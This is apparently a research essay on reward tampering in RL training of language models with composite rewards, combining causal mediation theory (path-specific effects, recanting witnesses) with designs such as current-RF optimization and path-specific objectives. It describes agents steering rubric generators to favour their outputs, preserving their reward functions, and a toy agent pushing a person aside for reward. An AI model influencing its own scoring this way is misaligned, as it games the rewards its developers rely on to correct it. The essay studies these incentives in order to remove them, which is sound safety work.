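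Timing also affects whether training reinforces this influence. GRPO reinforces a rollout according to its reward at the same step. If a report in DR Tulu leads the generator to add a criterion that favours it, the report's reward immediately rises relative to the others in its group, and training reinforces whatever led to the new criterion. A report that only makes the rubric easier for the next visit gets no extra reward, because $r_n$ doesn't depend on $\Theta_{n+1}$. Developers worried about steering could therefore apply new criteria only from the next visit onwards, though this would make feedback slower.

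### Judging the future by today's reward function

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent that can rewrite its own source code should judge future states by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues, who analysed this remedy, call it *current-RF optimization*. At time $k$, the agent sums $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ over future times $t$ instead of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$.

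For a composite reward, $\Theta_k$ consists of the tests, rubric, judge, reward model and aggregator, so the agent evaluates its plans with the current version of each. Only the copy that the agent uses for planning stays frozen, while the real parts can keep changing.

The agent can't influence $\Theta_k$ because it already exists when the agent acts. Some parts of the designs above don't exist yet at that point. DR Tulu's newest criteria don't exist until the reports are written, so a frozen copy could contain only the older ones. A self-written rubric has no earlier version to freeze.

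Suppose the developers freeze the rubric in the agent's objective but let the judge change. Imagine that the coding judge scores correctness and explanation, and that the old judge gives explanations only half the credit they deserve. The old rubric compensates with a weight of 0.4 on explanation. The developers then fix the judge and lower the weight to 0.25. Rollout A deserves 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for explanation, and rollout B deserves 0.7 and 1.0:

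| Rubric | Judge | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| new | new | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| old | new | 0.76 | 0.82 |

A is better under both reward functions that the developers used, but B is better under the mixture. The agent would also keep any incentive to influence the judge, because freezing only the rubric creates a path-specific objective, which blocks one causal path to the reward and leaves another open. Chen and colleagues avoid a related mismatch in RACE by comparing the gap that a new rubric produces between two responses with a stored gap from the old rubric. The gaps are comparable because the same frozen judge produced both.

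Even when the whole list is frozen, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it considers how future reward functions will change its actions. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has at the time, so it has a reason to preserve the current one. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If a rubric rewards long messages, a TI-considering coding agent might write only long ones so that the generator has no good short message to learn from.

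A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, so it has no reason to protect or change it. In the gridworld, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the parameter tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. This kind of agent suits an evolving rubric better, because the developers want the rubric to change.

Judging everything by an old reward function has a drawback, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if the system turned him into a believer. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the reward, the best long-term plan is to convert him. If his initial preferences determine it throughout, that incentive disappears, but a Bob who starts as a believer gets conspiracy theories forever. The paper calls this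 *reward lock-in*. A policy trained only on DR Tulu's initial criteria would be locked in too, so it would not be penalized for writing Python code in a survey. Lock-in is milder under current-RF optimization, since the agent takes a new copy of the reward function at every step.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the system predicts two future policies, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores both with a frozen copy of the agent's reward model and value function (its estimate of later rewards), and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Freezing both the reward model and the value function matters because a value function that had already learned from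 a reward hack could bring the hack's reward back into the comparison.

The method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three simulated robot tasks. It needs initial data free of reward hacking, and Opryshko and colleagues didn't test it on language models.

### Private, state-based and uninformative

Everitt and colleagues prove their results about current-RF agents under assumptions that composite rewards can easily violate. One is that the reward function is private and doesn't directly affect the state. Test files in the agent's repository fit this assumption poorly. DR Tulu comes closer to meeting it, because the policy never sees the criteria while it writes. Showing the policy a rubric breaks the assumption, since text in its context is part of the state it acts on. The agent then has a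 reason to influence the rubric apart from its role in scoring, because a good rubric helps it write a good answer.

*Think-with-Rubrics* provides some evidence of this. When Yu and colleagues trained on the golden rubric without $R_{\text{self}}$, the policy got no direct reward for meeting its own criteria, but its rubrics still improved. Freezing the scoring function wouldn't remove the incentive to improve them, which is desirable in this case.

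The reward function must also be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at a given time may depend on the current state but not on the current reward parameter. The format reward in *Think-with-Rubrics* violates this because it counts the criteria in the rubric. An agent that evaluated its future with the current format reward would still have an incentive to give its next rubric ten criteria.

Finally, the reward function must be *uninformative*, which means that knowing it doesn't help predict what will happen next:

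$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

About 52% of DR Tulu's evolving criteria state something specific that the report should contain, compared with 22% of the criteria that a model writes without searching. An agent that could read the evolving criteria would learn what its searches were likely to find, and might act to make the generator write more of them. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the assumption that the criteria are uninformative, because it plans as if it would never see a later reward function.

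## How path-specific interventions are defined

Current-RF optimization is one way to reward the agent for its effect on the task and not for its effect on the scoring. In the tampering diagram, this means crediting the agent only for the effect it has through the state of the world, $S_2$, and not for the effect it has through the reward function, $\Theta_2$.

An ordinary intervention doesn't always achieve this. Designers could hold $\Theta_2$ fixed when they evaluate an action, but they would have to choose its value, and they may want the scoring to change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a medical version of the problem. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches. The intervention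 $do(\text{headache} = 0)$ doesn't test this, because it also removes headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. The manufacturer needs to remove the arrow from the drug to headaches and leave the other causes of headaches in place.

### Passing a change along some arrows only

Roughly, according to Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, the effect of a cause along a path is how much the outcome would change if the change in the cause reached it only by that path. A classic example is the contraceptive pill. The pill can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If $X$ is taking the pill, $Z$ is pregnancy and $Y$ is thrombosis, the arrows are $X \to Z$, $Z \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. The equations are

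$$z = f_Z(x, u_Z) \qquad\qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)$$

where $u_Z$ and $u_Y$ stand for everything else about the woman that matters. Pearl's definition compares a new value $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, in four steps:

1. Choose the arrows along which the change may pass.
2. Work out the value of every variable under the baseline, with the same $u_Z$ and $u_Y$. Here, $\bar{z} = f_Z(\bar{x}, u_Z)$.
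3. Rewrite each equation so that the chosen arrows carry current values and all other arrows carry baseline values.
4. Set $X$ to $x$, compute $Y$, and subtract the value of $Y$ under the baseline.

If we choose only $X \to Y$, the result is the *natural direct effect*:

$$f_Y(x, \bar{z}, u_Y) - f_Y(\bar{x}, \bar{z}, u_Y)$$

If we choose $X \to Z \to Y$, it is the *natural indirect effect*:

$$f_Y(\bar{x}, f_Z(x, u_Z), u_Y) - f_Y(\bar{x}, \bar{z}, u_Y)$$

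Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk per 10,000 women is $1 + 3x + 12z$, and that half of them would become pregnant without the pill but only 10% with it. The average risk is $1 + 6 = 7$ without the pill and $1 + 3 + 1.2 = 5.2$ with it, so the total effect is $-1.8$. For the direct effect, we give every woman the pill but leave pregnancies as they would have been without it. The risk is then $1 + 3 + 6 = 10$, an increase of 3. For the indirect effect, we withhold the pill but reduce pregnancies to what they would have been with it. The risk is then $1 + 1.2 = 2.2$, a decrease of 4.8.

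The two effects add up to the total here because the risk is a simple sum, but they may not when paths interact. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The drug cures this patient, so its total effect is 1. But the direct effect is 0, because it compares no treatment with taking the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is also 0, because it compares no treatment with taking aspirin without the drug. If we start instead from the treated patient and withdraw the drug but keep the aspirin, the direct effect is $-1$. So a path-specific effect depends on the baseline as well as the path, and is not a fixed share of the total.

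### Edge interventions

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) describes such calculations as *edge interventions*. An edge intervention sets a variable to a value for one outgoing arrow and can set it to a different value for another. In the pill example, the direct effect uses "pill" for $X \to Y$ and "no pill" for $X \to Z$. The resulting outcome is $Y(x, Z(\bar{x}))$, where $Z(\bar{x})$ is the value of $Z$ under the baseline. The ordinary intervention $do(X = x)$ is the special case in which every outgoing arrow gets the same value.

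People can also choose actions to maximize a path-specific effect. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) considers HIV drugs, which differ in their chemical effect and in how reliably patients take them. It shows how to find the treatment with the best chemical effect for each patient while holding adherence at a reference level. This is useful for a clinic that can control adherence, even if its only data come from patients whose adherence varied.

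Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also define *path interventions*, which assign a separate value to each whole path. In the pill example, these are the same as edge interventions because each path from $X$ starts with its own arrow. The two kinds of intervention differ when two paths share an arrow and separate later.

### The recanting witness

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet. The researchers thought the workshops ($X$) would increase people's confidence ($W$) and help them find work ($Z$), and that both would improve their mental health ($Y$). Confidence could also help them find work. The diagram has arrows from $X$ to the other three variables, from $W$ to $Z$ and $Y$, and from $Z$ to $Y$.

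Suppose we want the part of the workshops' effect that passes through finding work. This includes the benefit of confidence in getting a job, so we open $X \to Z \to Y$ and $X \to W \to Z \to Y$, and block $X \to Y$ and $X \to W \to Y$. The outcome is

$$Y\big(\bar{x},\ W(\bar{x}),\ Z(x, W(x))\big)$$

Confidence has its workshop value $W(x)$ where it affects employment and its booklet value $W(\bar{x})$ where it affects mental health directly. A variable that takes two different values in this way is called a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), this happens when there is an open path from $X$ to $W$, an open path from $W$ to $Y$, and a blocked path from $W$ to $Y$.

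The problem disappears if we open only the path $X \to Z \to Y$. Confidence then keeps its booklet value throughout, and the outcome is $Y(\bar{x}, W(\bar{x}), Z(x, W(\bar{x})))$.

To see why a recanting witness makes estimation impossible, compare two imaginary populations, each made up of two equal groups:

| | Confidence with the booklet | Confidence with the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1, first half | high | high |
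| Population 1, second half | low | low |
| Population 2, first half | high | low |
| Population 2, second half | low | high |

In both populations, a trial would find half the people confident after the booklet and half confident after the workshop. Suppose that people find work exactly when they are confident, and are in good mental health exactly when their confidence matches their situation (high with a job, low without one). Everybody would then be in good mental health under either treatment. The path-specific effect depends on the mental health people would have with their confidence from the booklet and their job status from the workshop. These match for everybody in Population 1, so the effect there is zero, but they match for nobody in Population 2, where everybody's mental health would change from good to bad. A trial that recorded confidence, employment and mental health once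 per person couldn't distinguish the two populations, even if it also randomized confidence and employment.

Pearl gave a similar example in 2001 and left it to "inquisitive readers" to find out which path-specific effects experiments can determine. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derived graphical conditions for this. If the diagram includes all the relevant variables and their noise terms are independent, experiments can determine a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness.

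### Definition, estimation and real actions

Someone who doubts that a path-specific intervention is well defined may mean that the model doesn't determine its result, that no experiment could measure its result, or that no real action corresponds to the intervention. A recanting witness supports only some of these objections.

A model with complete equations always determines the result, because we can compute $W(x)$ and $W(\bar{x})$ from the same noise and put each value where the formula requires it. Each of the two populations above is such a model. The diagram alone doesn't determine the result, and neither do the probabilities that a trial would reveal.

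Estimation is difficult even without a recanting witness. The outcome $Y(x, Z(\bar{x}))$ in the pill example combines taking the pill with the pregnancies that would have occurred without it, and nobody is ever in both situations. Pearl notes that measuring it directly would require testing the same people twice, under both conditions. Researchers usually make a *cross-world* assumption instead, namely that $Y(x, z)$ is independent of $Z(\bar{x})$. If nothing else confounds the variables, the average outcome is then

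$$\mathbb{E}[Y(x, Z(\bar{x}))] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z]\, P(z \mid \bar{x})$$

Every term on the right side of the formula comes from ordinary data. In the invented example, the risk on the pill is 16 for pregnant women and 4 for the others. Half of the women would be pregnant without the pill, so the formula gives $0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 4 = 10$, as before. But Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can verify the cross-world assumption.

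Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen work out which interventions need this kind of assumption. Their results, for diagrams in which researchers observe every variable, are as follows:

| Intervention | What it sets | Can data determine the result under assumptions an ideal trial could test? | And with cross-world assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | a variable, for all its effects | yes | yes |
| Edge | a variable, separately for each outgoing arrow | only if it amounts to a node intervention | yes |
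| Path | a variable, separately for each outgoing path | only if it amounts to a node intervention | only if it amounts to an edge intervention |

A path intervention amounts to an edge intervention if all the paths that start with the same arrow get the same value. This condition fails in the recanting witness case, as in the job-search example, because $X \to W \to Z \to Y$ and $X \to W \to Y$ start with the same arrow but need different values. Under stronger assumptions, data can still determine the result of any path intervention, for example if every equation is linear and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also suggest that cross-world assumptions may be testable for special objects, such as logic gates in a digital circuit.

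In the *interventionist* approach, one tries to find a real action that corresponds to the intervention by splitting the treatment into components that each act along one path. Suppose that smoking affects cardiovascular disease only through nicotine. We can then split "smoking" into two variables, nicotine and everything else in the smoke. Ordinary cigarettes deliver both, abstaining delivers neither, and nicotine-free cigarettes deliver only the rest of the smoke. Switching a smoker to nicotine-free cigarettes removes the effect of smoking on cardiovascular disease and leaves its other effects in place, except any that also depend on nicotine.

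Splitting the treatment this way turns the edge intervention into an ordinary intervention on two variables, which a trial can test without finding out what the same person would have done under a different treatment. If the noise terms are independent and there is no recanting witness, the result agrees with Pearl's calculation. If there is a recanting witness, it has to be split too. When the witness is confidence, for example, a workshop would have to increase the confidence people show in job interviews without increasing the confidence that affects their mood.

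Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise researchers to discuss edge interventions only where they can at least conceive of assigning just the component of the treatment that influences one particular consequence. They compare this with the usual rule that ordinary interventions should be discussed only where somebody could in principle assign the treatment.

Some policies meet this standard by removing an arrow. Pearl's example is a law against asking job applicants about their gender. If employers have no other way of knowing it, gender can no longer affect hiring directly, though it can still have an effect through qualifications. The job-search workshops are a harder case. Researchers can estimate the effect along $X \to Z \to Y$ under cross-world assumptions, but it is unclear which part of a workshop would help people find work without changing anything else about them.

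### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents to maximize a path-specific effect. It divides the state of the world into a *delicate* part, $Z$, and a *robust* part, $S$. A state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. One example is people's political beliefs. Another is the physical implementation of a reward function, since a modified function might not penalize its own modification.

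The agent evaluates a possible action $a$ against a default action $\bar{a}$. It assumes some policy $\pi$ for its later actions, forecasts how the delicate state would develop after $\bar{a}$, and then calculates the total reward that would follow $a$ if the delicate state developed in that way:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

This objective equals the path-specific effect of $a$, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. The forecast $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ doesn't depend on $a$, so the modified diagram has no path from the action through the delicate state to the reward. An agent optimal for this objective therefore has no control incentive on the delicate state.

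Designers still have to choose the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Forecast of the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what would happen under a trusted default policy | designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | what a rule predicts from the previous state | designers know how the delicate state tends to change naturally |
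| Fixed state | no change from the present | they can record the present state and expect little change |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics. Current-RF optimization uses the fixed-state baseline, with the reward function as the delicate state.

The objective has a recanting witness once it covers more than one time step. The agent's action changes the robust state $S_1$, which affects the reward both directly, along an open path, and through the next delicate state, $Z_2$, along a blocked one. Experiments therefore can't determine the effect in general. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the objective in simulation, where designers can make the assumptions needed to compute both values of $S_1$, one for each path. (Their statement of the recanting-witness condition contains a stray "no", which reverses its meaning.)

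An inaccurate forecast still removes the incentive, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's action. But it may make the agent choose badly in other respects, because the agent evaluates its actions as if the forecast were correct.

### An ice cream and a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking a long path gives a reward of 1. Taking a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the short path. The delicate state in this example is the person's position.

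A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state baseline, so it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, barging achieves nothing and the short path is blocked, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1. Its lower reward is intended, since the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If we subtract 11 for barging, the standard agent scores $-1$ and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

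The agent still responds to the current delicate state. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, or because the agent barges by accident, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in and then took the cleared path, and its average corrected score fell to 0.9.

The agent also has no reason to protect the person, because removing its incentive to use the delicate state doesn't give it an incentive to preserve that state. If two long paths were equally good and one would knock the person into the river, the agent would be indifferent between them.

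### Preferences that drift anyway

The second experiment shows how much this difference can matter. Farquhar and colleagues used an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose which articles to show and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. All users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst, which favors networks whose users have become more predictable.

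The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, since it seems fair to win loyalty by giving good recommendations. When selecting the best networks, they scored each one as if preferences had followed the baseline. The policy baseline used preferences simulated under random recommendations, while the fixed-state baseline used the users' original preferences.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences continued to drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they show the same topics more often. The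 path-specific objective had removed the incentive to change preferences, but accurate recommendations still changed them as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays closed if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. The simulated users' preferences are manipulable but not stable.

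One example of harmful side effects is enough to show that a system is unstable, but showing that a system is stable is much harder, because stability depends on which actions the agent has other reasons to take. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Even for these systems, the assumption can fail if the reward and the harm are correlated. If the content that most interests some users also radicalizes them, a recommender can radicalize them without any incentive to do so.

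## Path-specific interventions on a composite reward

Measuring a path-specific effect directly would require an experiment that puts the same person in both conditions. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that a person who has been in the first condition usually can't then be put in the second, though a valid cross-over trial is feasible in rare cases.

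A training system can run this experiment on any scorer that keeps no memory between calls. Developers can save two versions of a rollout and send either one to any scorer, as often as they like. So for the coding example we can ask whether somebody could carry out a path-specific intervention, as well as whether the equations define it. (All the rollouts below are short enough that $P = 0$.)

### Scorers with separate calls

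Suppose the coding agent's baseline version fixes the bug but doesn't handle errors, and a new version adds error handling. The final message is the same. Both versions have correct format and pass the tests, and the reward model gives both 0.5. The judge gives the baseline 0.6 and the new version 0.9:

$$r_{\text{baseline}} = 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.78 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.87$$

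To find the effect through the judge, the developers send the new version to the judge and the baseline to every other scorer. This is an edge intervention because the arrow from the rollout to $J$ carries one value and the arrows to $F$, $T$ and $M$ carry another. The effect is $0.3 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.09$.

Here the total effect is also 0.09, because only the judge's score changes. If the new version also had a message that raised $M$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and the judge's scores were as before, the total effect would be 0.15, with 0.09 through the judge and 0.06 through the reward model. With $F = 1$ the aggregator is a weighted sum, so the effects through separate scorers always add up to the total effect.

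The developers could get the same result by scoring the new version normally and then overwriting $J$ with 0.6 to see how much the reward falls. This works because only the aggregator uses $J$. Separate calls also meet Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's condition for discussing edge interventions, because the part of the treatment that influences one consequence is the copy of the rollout that the training system sends to one scorer.

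### Gates

Suppose the baseline also contains a markup mistake, so it fails the format rule. Its reward is 0, and the new version's is still 0.87. Changing only $F$ raises the reward to 0.78. Changing only $J$ leaves it at 0, because the gate is still closed. The two path effects add up to 0.78, and the remaining 0.09 of the total change is an interaction, which appears only when both scores change.

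Robins and colleagues use a pair of formulas that split a total effect without a remainder. A *pure* effect starts from the baseline and changes one path. A *total* effect along a path starts from the new version and changes that path back. Adding a pure effect along one path to a total effect along the other always gives the whole change, and there are two ways to do it:

| | Through the format rule | Through the judge | Sum |
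|---|---|---|---|
| Format changes first | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Judge changes first | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both rows are correct, and both interventions can be run, but they measure different effects. If the format had stayed wrong, the judge's higher score would have added nothing to the reward. If the judge's score had not reflected the error handling, the new version's reward would have been 0.09 lower. No intervention on the pipeline changes the reward by 0.045, the contribution that averaging the rows would assign to the judge.

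$J$ may have no baseline value when the gate is closed, because developers can save money by not calling the judge when the format is wrong. Someone would then have to run the judge separately to get the score. If the markup mistake also prevents the training system from finding the final message, they would first have to decide what the judge should read.

A single score can also contain a gate. *SWE-Master* (2026) trains coding agents with two sets of tests. One set reproduces the bug and must go from failing to passing, and the other checks that existing features still work. The reward is 1 only if every test in both sets passes. Suppose $T$ works this way, and a baseline fails one test in each set while the new version passes everything. Running the first set on the new version and the second on the baseline leaves $T$ at 0, and so does the reverse. Both pure effects are therefore zero,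 although the total change in reward through $T$ is 0.5. If both sets run on the new version, switching either one back to the baseline loses the whole 0.5.

Some formulas act as gates without having an explicit gate term. Shao and colleagues score each cited claim as $2sp/(s+p)$, where $s$ is support (whether the cited text backs the claim) and $p$ is relevance. Raising both from 0 to 1 raises the claim's score from 0 to 1, but raising only one leaves it at 0. Full support from an irrelevant passage ($s=1$, $p=0$) is hard to find in a report, although it is easy to enter into the formula.

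### Effects on the advantage

The reward may not be the outcome that matters, since training uses the advantage. Return to the baseline with correct format and a reward of 0.78, and put it in a group with one other rollout, which has $T = 1$, $J = 0.75$, $M = 0.625$ and a reward of 0.85. The new version raises $J$ to 0.9 and, this time, $M$ to 1.0. These are the effects on its advantage:

| Scores that change | New $r$ | Effect under GRPO | Effect under GDPO, before batch scaling |
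|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 0.87 | +1.41 | +0.42 |
| $M$ | 0.88 | +1.41 | +0.28 |
| both | 0.97 | +1.41 | +0.71 |

Under GRPO, either change alone lifts the rollout's reward above the other's, and with two rollouts, only which one scores higher matters. The separate effects therefore add up to twice the total effect, even though the aggregator is a plain sum. Under GDPO, they add up to the total, apart from rounding, because GDPO normalizes each score separately. So a claim that "the judge contributed 0.09" holds for the reward, but we can't assume that the judge contributed the same proportion of the update.

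### A test log with two readers

The scorers so far had nothing in common except the rollout. In the coding pipeline, however, the training system extracts $T$ from the test log, and the judge reads the same log. Compare a baseline whose code is still broken with a new version that works. Suppose the judge's score depends as follows on the log and on the submission, meaning the code change and the message:

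| | Failing log | Passing log |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline submission | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New submission | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With $F = 1$ and $M = 0.5$, the baseline gets $0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19$ and the new version gets 0.87, a difference of 0.68.

To find how much of this effect passes through $T$ alone, we have to open the path rollout → log → $T$ → $r$ and block the path rollout → log → $J$ → $r$. The code that extracts $T$ must then receive a log that shows a pass, while the judge receives one that shows a failure. The log is a recanting witness because it would need to have both values at once.

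Ordinary training data don't always determine the result. Robins and colleagues consider treatments split into components, such as nicotine and the rest of the smoke. They prove that, if researchers observe every variable in the diagram, data without mixed treatments determine the result of a mixed treatment exactly when no variable has arrows from both components. Here the components are the version of the rollout meant for the tests and the version meant for the judge. A single log would have arrows from both, so data from ordinary training would not determine the result.

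Software can split the log too. The training system runs the tests once on each version and saves both logs. It then extracts $T$ from one log and puts the other in the judge's prompt. No assumption about unobservable combinations is necessary, because the developers can produce each combination and look at the result:

| Log used for $T$ | Log the judge reads | Submission the judge reads | $r$ | Change from baseline |
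|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.19 | 0 |
| new | baseline | baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| baseline | new | baseline | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| baseline | baseline | new | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| new | new | new | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The three single changes add up to 0.62. The remaining 0.06 comes from an interaction inside the judge, which scores working code higher when the log shows that it works. "The effect through the judge" is therefore ambiguous. It is 0.03 if only the submission changes and 0.18 if the log in the judge's prompt changes too.

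Having both logs removes the difficulty that made the two populations in the job-search example indistinguishable. Some of the prompts still make little sense, however. In the row with a change of 0.03, the judge reads working code alongside a log that shows it failing. The log may list errors on lines that the new version no longer contains. If the message says that all the tests pass, the judge may treat this as a lie and lower the score.

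The resulting 0.4 correctly measures the judge's response to that prompt, but it is poor evidence of how much the new code contributes to the judge's score in normal training, where the log and the code almost always agree. Removing every mention of test results from both messages would make the contradiction less obvious, but the log would still disagree with the code.

Some systems already separate the two readers. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) builds test tasks from the history of software projects. An agent prepares and runs the tests, and a language-model judge reads the record of that run and the code changes. A separate program then rebuilds the environment and reruns the tests. It takes the test command and settings from the agent's final reported experiment, so it repeats that experiment instead of an earlier trial run. Developers could supply different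 versions to the judge and the rerun program without rewriting either.

In *SWE-World* (2026), by contrast, a model simulates the tests instead of running them. It reads the patch and the test code, writes a test report, and then gives the final verdict in the same continuous output. To make the verdict depend on a different report, someone would have to stop the model after the report, replace the report, and let the model continue.

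### Matching the noise

Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect holds all background factors fixed while the cause changes. If tests or judges can return different results for the same input, developers have to take steps to hold those factors fixed.

Suppose the working code passes its tests only 90% of the time, because one test depends on timing. If the training system runs the tests once for $T$ and again for the judge, the two logs differ $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time, even though both readers get the same version. With the judge scores above, the average reward is 0.805 whether or not the readers share a log, because the aggregator adds the scores. But the standard deviation falls from about 0.20 with a shared log to 0.16 with separate ones, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So the system should run the tests once per version and copy the log to every reader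 meant to get that version.

Comparing two versions is harder because the environment can change between runs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that a test verdict depends on the container image, the program that selects software packages, the network, and limits on processor time, memory and running time. If the tests download packages during grading, an update to one of those packages can change the result.

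Freezing the environment, the obvious remedy, may favor one version of the code over the other. On some tasks in the training system Lego-RL, the stored packages are those the reference solution needs. A correct fix that needs a different version of a package can't download it, so it fails and gets the same reward as a broken fix. Comparing this fix with a baseline would make the code look responsible for a low score that the package store caused.

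A judge that samples its answers raises a further question, which is what it would mean for two calls to have the same noise. Imagine that the coding judge returns only 0 or 1, and that it returns 1 for 60% of calls on the baseline and 90% of calls on the new version. The average effect on the reward is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, as before. The effect on a particular pair of calls depends on how we pair them:

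| Pairing of the random draws | Score rises | Score falls | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| one random number decides both calls | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| independent draws | 36% | 6% | 58% |

For the first row, we draw one number between 0 and 1. The baseline gets a score of 1 if the number is below 0.6, and the new version gets a score of 1 if it is below 0.9. A real judge writes an explanation token by token, so after the first difference in wording, using the same random seed no longer gives the two calls the same noise in any obvious sense. Developers can choose a rule for pairing the draws, but the judge's weights don't determine one.

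The average doesn't depend on the pairing as long as the outcome is a weighted sum, so developers can call the judge many times on each version and subtract the averages. This shortcut fails when the outcome multiplies random scores together, or when it is a GRPO advantage.

Turning off the sampling isn't always possible either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran most of their judges at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token, but one vendor enforced a temperature of 1. They shuffled the answer options with a recorded seed and reused the same order in later runs, which matches that one source of noise exactly across runs. They also resent a tenth of the material to see how much the verdicts changed when the input stayed the same. A path effect of 0.09 means little if repeating the same call changes the reward by as much.

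### Criteria in a shared call

The judge's score usually combines several criteria, and developers may want to isolate the effect that passes through one of them. How the training system calls the judge determines whether they can.

Shao and colleagues' judge prompt contains the question, the response, a single criterion and an instruction to judge only that criterion, so a rubric with ten criteria takes ten calls. Developers can send the new version of the response for the criterion on error handling and the baseline response for the other nine. The effect on the rubric score is the change in that criterion's score times its weight, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

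Zhao and colleagues' evaluator receives the whole rubric in one call. For each criterion in turn, it writes the name, a score, and comments on strengths and possible improvements. The call has only one place for the response, so the evaluator can't score one version on the first criterion and another on the second. Each later score may also depend on the scores and comments before it in the output.

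Suppose the coding judge works like this and has two equally weighted criteria, error handling and clarity of the message. The message is identical in both versions:

| | Error handling | Clarity | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one call | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New version, one call | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The clarity score went up although the message didn't change. Developers could take 0.8 for error handling from the second call and 0.8 for clarity from the first, which gives an effect of $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06$ instead of 0.09. But this only changes the numbers the aggregator adds up. It doesn't show what the judge would have written about clarity if it had seen the new version only when scoring error handling. Only separate calls let developers intervene on what the judge reads for each criterion.

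There is good evidence that shared calls affect verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts from separate calls with verdicts from one joint call on the same conversations. With Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual criteria, but on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated calls with different seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. Changing the order of the criteria could also reverse a verdict.

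The paper also reports results for judges trained to give the same verdicts in both modes. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, training raised the share of cases with complete agreement from 22% to 59% for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 25% to 42% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model didn't improve on HealthBench. So training can reduce the interference, but it didn't make a joint call equivalent to separate ones.

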